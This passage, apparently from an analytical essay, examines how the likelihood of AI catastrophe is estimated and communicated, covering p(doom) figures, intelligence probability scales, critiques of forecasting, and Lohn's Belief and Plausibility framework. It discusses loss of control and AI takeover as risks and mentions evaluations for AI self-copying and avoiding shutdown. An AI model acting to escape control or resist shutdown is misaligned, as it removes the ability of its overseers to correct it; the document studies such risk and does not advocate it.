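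A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for a figure. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he answers that it looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These statements are compatible, because a steady 10 percent a year comes to about 27 percent over three years (1 − 0.9³), and Christiano thinks much of the danger lies beyond the first year.

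On the Directive 203 scale, however, an event with a 10 percent chance is "very unlikely". An intelligence analyst would have to use that phrase for a danger that Christiano calls high, and both would be using English correctly. "Very unlikely" describes only the odds, while "high risk" also reflects how bad the outcome would be. A one in ten chance of rain is low, but nobody would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. Kent had run into the same difficulty with "improbable" in footnote 13. Giving the number helped in this case, because someone who heard only "high risk" could not have known whether it meant 10 percent or 50.

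The number also came to look more precise as it spread. Christiano compared two orders of magnitude, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presents a point estimate. Christiano's wording would fit any estimate closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent on a logarithmic scale, which means anything above roughly 3 percent.

### The bottom of the scale

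The official scale is least useful where many of these estimates fall. Its lowest range, "almost no chance", runs from 1 to 5 percent, so it has no term for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. On this scale, the AI experts' 3 percent is "almost no chance" and the concerned group's initial 25 percent is "unlikely", though few people would use that word for a one in four chance of an existential catastrophe.

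A small difference in probability can make a large difference in expected loss. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is 32 million lives at a probability of 0.4 percent and 240 million, or 7.5 times as many, at 3 percent. A programme that could remove the danger at a cost equivalent to 1 percent of the full loss would be worth funding at 3 percent but not at 0.4 percent.

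The Brier score barely reflects the difference between 0.4 and 3 percent. If the true chance is 0.4 percent and a forecaster says 3 percent, the expected score worsens by (0.03 − 0.004)², or 0.000676. Saying 52.6 percent when the true chance is 50 percent worsens it by the same amount, though that error would seldom change a decision. The 2018 finding that the official scale reduces forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 percent is therefore little evidence about the value of precision here. But the calculation shows only the value of telling 0.4 percent from 3 percent, not whether anyone can do so. That second question raises the charge of false precision, which covers three complaints that need different answers.

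### More digits than skill

One complaint is about the digits themselves. In 2025 a blogger published a p(doom) of 2.76 percent by 2040 and showed the working. He gave probabilities to a series of claims, such as 15 percent that AGI would not arrive by 2040 and 50 percent that the most powerful AI would not try to conquer the universe. Combining them gave 30.63 percent. He then multiplied by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed to be unworried too:

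0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

The answer's digits come from multiplying inputs, several of which the author admitted were little more than "vibes". If he had chosen 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the superforecasters, the answer would have been 4.1 percent. That factor also relied on the 0.12 percent from FRI's debate, where the organisers had picked the skeptics for their skepticism.

The author also multiplied a probability by three Bayes factors, which should multiply odds instead. A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A probability of 30.63 percent is odds of about 0.442 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.0397 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8 percent, so even the first digit of 2.76 is wrong on the author's own assumptions. He had believed before starting that the answer was between 1 and 5 percent, and the calculation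 gave him no good reason to be more exact.

Rounding addresses this complaint. Christiano asked readers in 2023 to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who reached 19 percent and warned that she might change it tomorrow. Small probabilities need rounding by ratio, to something like "1 in 30", since rounding to the nearest ten points would turn both 0.4 and 3 percent into zero. The blogger's working is more useful than his digits, because anyone who rejects the 0.2 can replace it and recalculate, which nobody can do with "unlikely".

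### Numbers that imply evidence

A rounded number can still mislead. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people trust figures more than words because figures usually have a sound basis, such as an insurer's accident records, whereas a p(doom) may be only a guess. They also doubt that a p(doom) communicates well, because policymakers turn the number back into the kind of vague fear that experts started with. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

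One remedy is to add a caveat about analytic confidence. An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, offered another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". The employee argued that "negligible" is itself an estimate, based on the same thin evidence as a number would be, and that readers cannot tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million.

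The caveat can still get lost, as the headline about Christiano shows. Friedman's 2017 experiments concerned hostage raids and similar near-term choices, so they cannot settle how people read a p(doom).

### No method to justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument starts from the political principle that a government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts what they may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. If the government relies on a probability, somebody must be able to explain where that probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three possible sources.

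The first is past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro belonged to several reference classes, including failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

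A second way to estimate a risk is from theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid strike, but scientists can estimate the risk by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Some people have used the human brain's computing power to estimate how much AGI would need, but those estimates rest on shaky assumptions and don't cover loss of control.

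That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction, and the outcome would come too late to score the forecast. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed partly avoiding this delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's judgements. In FRI's tournament, people who did this well gave lower estimates of AI risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often talk to each other.

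Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring cannot detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

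That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and the number of questions needed falls to the order of 100,000. Checking calibration directly takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of the events happens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected, but it is harder to find 300 events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to apply.

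The Metaculus employee answered that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, yet governments must judge it, and that forecasts are useful partly because they change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. That rose to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while newspapers were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it was one event, a few weeks away, with troops visibly massing, so it offers no evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event decades ahead.

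The blogger Scott Alexander has defended what he calls "non-Frankfurtian" probabilities, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay on bullshit. He holds that a probability can honestly express a belief about a unique event without implying that the belief rests on much information. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to governments acting on these particular estimates, which a general defence of subjective probability does not address.

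Their own advice is open to a similar objection. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle, but someone who thinks the danger is high could equally ask for policies that make sense if the risk is large. Marcus adds that people aren't safe from a danger just because they can't estimate it well.

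Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, suggests starting from the decision. If a government would do the same thing at any probability between 10 and 90 percent, it only needs to establish that the risk lies in that range. This approach helps little if the government's threshold for acting lies between 0.4 and 3 percent.

### Rival models and shared evidence

In 2026 another critic tried to show that the difficulty would remain even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The critic calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid strike is canonical because each new observation of orbits brings everyone's estimates closer together, but the critic considers the chance of AI doom "non-canonical".

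The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. That ratio compares how strongly two hypotheses predicted what people then observed. Suppose AI leads to catastrophe under one hypothesis and stays safe under the other, but both predict the same events until then. The ratio for those events is 1, so people who began at 25 percent and 0.1 percent both keep their estimates. Some evidence may even move their estimates further apart. If a new AI model finds many software flaws, one person may see a dangerous capability and the other a tool for defence.

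The critic also objects to defining doom as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because no finite period of history can prove that a loss is permanent. This objection applies to some definitions of existential catastrophe but not to FRI's tournament question, which is whether fewer than 5,000 people remain by a given date.

One reply gives the example of aliens who see a moon-sized object heading for their planet. They have never experienced such an impact, but they know enough physics to expect disaster. Similarly, people can learn about AI risk from what they know of algorithms, economics and politics. The critic answers that the aliens agree on how impacts work, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

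FRI's debate gives a partial answer to how far evidence can settle that disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. That is close to the critic's prediction, though not zero, and the skeptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The critic similarly proposes that rivals agree in advance which observable events would precede a catastrophe, and in which direction each event should move their estimates.

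## How AI risk is described to governments

Officials also learn about AI risk from documents that governments commission or publish, which express likelihood in different ways. Britain's cyber security agency uses probability words with published numerical ranges. An international group of scientists gives percentages for the pace of AI progress, but uses only undefined words for the risk that people will lose control of AI.

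### "A realistic possibility"

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment called *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment's key judgements contain seven statements of likelihood. Five use "almost certainly", one uses "highly likely" and one uses "realistic possibility".

These words come from the probability yardstick, a likelihood scale maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the ranges, and the NCSC's assessment contains an example for all but one of them.

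| Term | Range | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | None |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag or do not change |
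| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar ones |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Criminals use AI more by 2027 |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner |

"Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule that "possible" takes no modifier, but it does less harm than "serious possibility" did in 1951 because readers can look up the range. Those who don't could easily miss that the phrase means "slightly less likely than not". It can also confuse readers used to the American scale, because a 42 percent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one.

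The NCSC's readers can work out the probabilities it assigns, but they often can't tell exactly what it is forecasting. It gives at least a 95 percent chance that AI will make parts of cyber intrusion "more effective and efficient", but doesn't say whether to expect 5 percent more attacks or five times as many. It doesn't define how much "more vulnerable" critical systems would have to become, so nobody could score that forecast in 2027. It also gives no confidence ratings, which PHIA treats as a separate part of describing uncertainty.

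PHIA explains that analysts use words "to avoid interpretation of judgements as being overly precise", since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. This is a fair objection to writing "43 percent" but a weak one to writing "about 40 to 50 percent", which is no more precise than the phrase it defines. PHIA's better argument is that a fixed scale makes analysts decide how likely something is before they write that it "might happen". In its common analytical standards, PHIA accordingly tells analysts to explain any probability wording that is not on the scale.

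### Loss of control without odds

The *International AI Safety Report* series began after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 and asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

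Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because they would be so severe. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Their section on it gives no probability and does not assign a numerical range to any of these terms.

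"Sufficiently likely" is especially hard to interpret because it depends on what the speaker thinks is at stake. One expert may consider a one in a thousand chance of human extinction sufficient, and another may require one in ten. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, whose estimate was 0.12 percent, could belong to either of the two camps that Bengio and colleagues describe. Readers can at least learn from this wording that experts disagree, which they couldn't from the Yugoslav estimate, but not that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

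Loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving. Readers who want an overall probability would have to make their own estimate of the chance of each condition, given the ones before it, and multiply the three.

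The same document gives percentages elsewhere, including results from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, at some point in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. However, the document also presents four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and calls all four "plausible" without indicating which are more likely.

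Bengio and colleagues list poor "uncertainty estimation" among the evidence gaps on loss of control, and say there is too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities will grow into such a risk. That is a good reason to give a wide probability range, but a weaker one to give no range. They also write that governments wanted the document so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which is difficult without some estimate of the likelihood.

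Readers could mistake a single figure in an official document for a consensus. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor a member of the writing group. Both think such probabilities are too unreliable for policy, though this does not show that their view decided the wording. The writers could have avoided the problem by printing opposing groups' estimates side by side, as they did for faster AI progress, although those forecasts differ in that people will soon be able to check them.

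### How people read the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) tested several scales against the meanings people give to probability words.

The first study used survey answers about eight sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Each sentence contained one of four probability phrases. Participants had the IPCC's table of meanings available, and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. They later did the same for the phrases without the sentences.

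Ho and colleagues built new scales from the answers that more than 300 Americans gave about the phrases when they were shown on their own. In the more successful method, they turned each person's three numbers for a phrase into a curve showing how well each probability fitted it. They then averaged the curves for each phrase and put the boundary between two phrases at the probability where one began to fit better than the other.

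| Phrase | IPCC's range | Range from readers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

They then compared the scales with British and Australian participants' answers about the sentences. Only 27 percent of the British best estimates and 25 percent of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges, even though participants could consult its table. The new scale's ranges included 50 percent of the British estimates and 45 percent of the Australian ones. Some of that improvement may come from the new scale's wider ranges at the two ends.

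In the second study, Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. They built scales from the ratings and tested them against the judgements of 27 British analysts. The better of the new scales matched 79 percent of the British judgements, compared with 56 percent for the scale UK Defence Intelligence then used and 53 percent for the American one. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements fitted the American scale better than the British one.

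Low probabilities were particularly hard to convey in words. The British analysts' best match for "remote chance" averaged about 17 percent, although the Defence Intelligence scale defined it as below 10 percent. Their answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 31 percentage points. The samples were small, and PHIA says that academic research informed its present yardstick, so the result may not apply to that yardstick. But many estimates of AI catastrophe are in this low range, where a reader who misunderstands a phrase can take the risk to be several times higher than intended. Ho and colleagues did not test "realistic possibility", which then covered 25 to 50 percent on the Defence Intelligence scale.

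They recommend printing numbers beside the words when the evidence is too weak to justify numbers alone. A writer could then narrow the range where the evidence allows, for example by writing "very likely (90 to 95 percent)" even if "very likely" normally means anything above 85 percent. Neither of their studies tested this format, but the first showed that a separate table is not enough, which is a reason to put the range in the sentence. Readers would then still see the number when a journalist quotes the sentence without the scale. Some misunderstandings would remain, because some readers take a figure to mean "at least" or "at most" that much.

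### How language models read them

An official may now ask a language model to summarise an assessment, which adds another step of interpretation between the analyst and the decision. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

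The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave the other expressions higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model describes a fault as "unlikely", a reader may therefore infer a lower probability than the model would assign to that word. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers used only one wording of their instructions, and people's usage may have changed since the older studies.

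Models also have trouble turning numerical probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine models usually repeated their word choices for the same probability but did not reliably use stronger words for higher probabilities.

### Belief and Plausibility

Even a reader who knows the exact probability does not know how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

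Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a weight of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At least two sides are blank, so the chance of rolling a star is at most 4/6, which is its Plausibility. Someone who has to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

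The same information can be written as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. For AI, *C* is certainty in catastrophe, *N* is certainty in no catastrophe, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*, or *C* + *I*. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

As a result, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25 percent:

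0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and sees a one in four chance of catastrophe. An expert who gives the second knows almost nothing, but the little evidence they have weighs three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25 percent" can't tell these positions apart, but would have good reason to commission more research in the second case.

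Lohn also shows that the skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate could, in principle, have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.1 percent could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25 percent from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked them the questions needed to find out whether they had the same Belief.

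### How much depends on the conversion

Lohn's formula assumes, in effect, that the unseen sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Another simple rule treats each unseen side as having a fifty-fifty chance of a star, which makes the probability *C* + *I*/2 and changes the results greatly.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
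| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Skeptics, hypothetical | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned group, hypothetical | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

Under Lohn's formula, the concerned group's probability is 250 times the skeptics', but with an equal split it is only twice as high on the same evidence. When ignorance is large, the result depends heavily on the conversion rule. Analysts cannot use the evidence to choose a rule, because the rules differ in what they assume where evidence is missing. They face the same problem in reverse when they try to work out a triplet from an expert's stated probability.

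High Plausibility can also mislead. In the third row, catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7 percent, but the absence of catastrophe has one of 99.9 percent. Both figures mean only that hardly any evidence rules out either outcome. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy, but a minister who saw only the figure for catastrophe would be reacting mainly to a lack of evidence. The everyday sense of "plausible" makes this mistake more likely.

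### Combining experts

An analyst who combines several experts' estimates faces further choices. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. The analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent the experts' ignorance or their certainty that no catastrophe will occur.

If one expert gives catastrophe a weight of 0.15 and safety 0.85, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, neither leaves any weight for ignorance. Their agreement on catastrophe then has a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest, which makes the belief in catastrophe 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2 percent.

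| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules treat the experts as independent sources, so two people who each think catastrophe is unlikely count as stronger evidence against it than either alone. But AI experts often read the same papers. When evidence is shared, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. For these two experts, with the remainder counted as certainty, it gives about 17 percent, four times the figure from Dempster's rule.

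Lohn concedes that the choice of rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that no rule is always best. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit as probabilities, since both are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". The new quantities could be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But they could be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim, as it can be with a witness in court. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and the two questions are useful for that even if nobody calculates anything from the answers.

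### Probability, range and confidence

A writer can convey much of the same information without a new vocabulary by giving a probability, a range and a statement of analytic confidence. The expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] could say "25 percent, with high confidence". The one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could say "25 percent, but almost any figure is defensible, and my confidence is very low".

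Under PHIA's existing procedure, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. In a supporting statement, they identify the main source of uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The officials at the National War College used such information when they had it.

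In an assessment of AI risk, the result might read, with invented figures: "We put the chance of this catastrophe by 2100 at about 3 percent. Informed estimates run from 0.1 to 25 percent. Our confidence is low because there is no comparable case and because tests do not reliably show how AI systems will behave once in use." An official considering a programme worth funding only if the risk exceeds 1 percent could see that the central estimate supports funding it and that some informed people would disagree.

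The range needs a label saying whether it describes the spread of expert opinion, as in this example, or one analyst's doubts about their own figure. A panel of like-minded experts could produce a narrow range from very little evidence. Lohn objects to full probability distributions for a related reason, which is that the analyst must choose a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. A plain range avoids that choice but does not separate the evidence for catastrophe from the evidence against it. The analyst can separate them in the confidence statement by answering Lohn's two questions in words.
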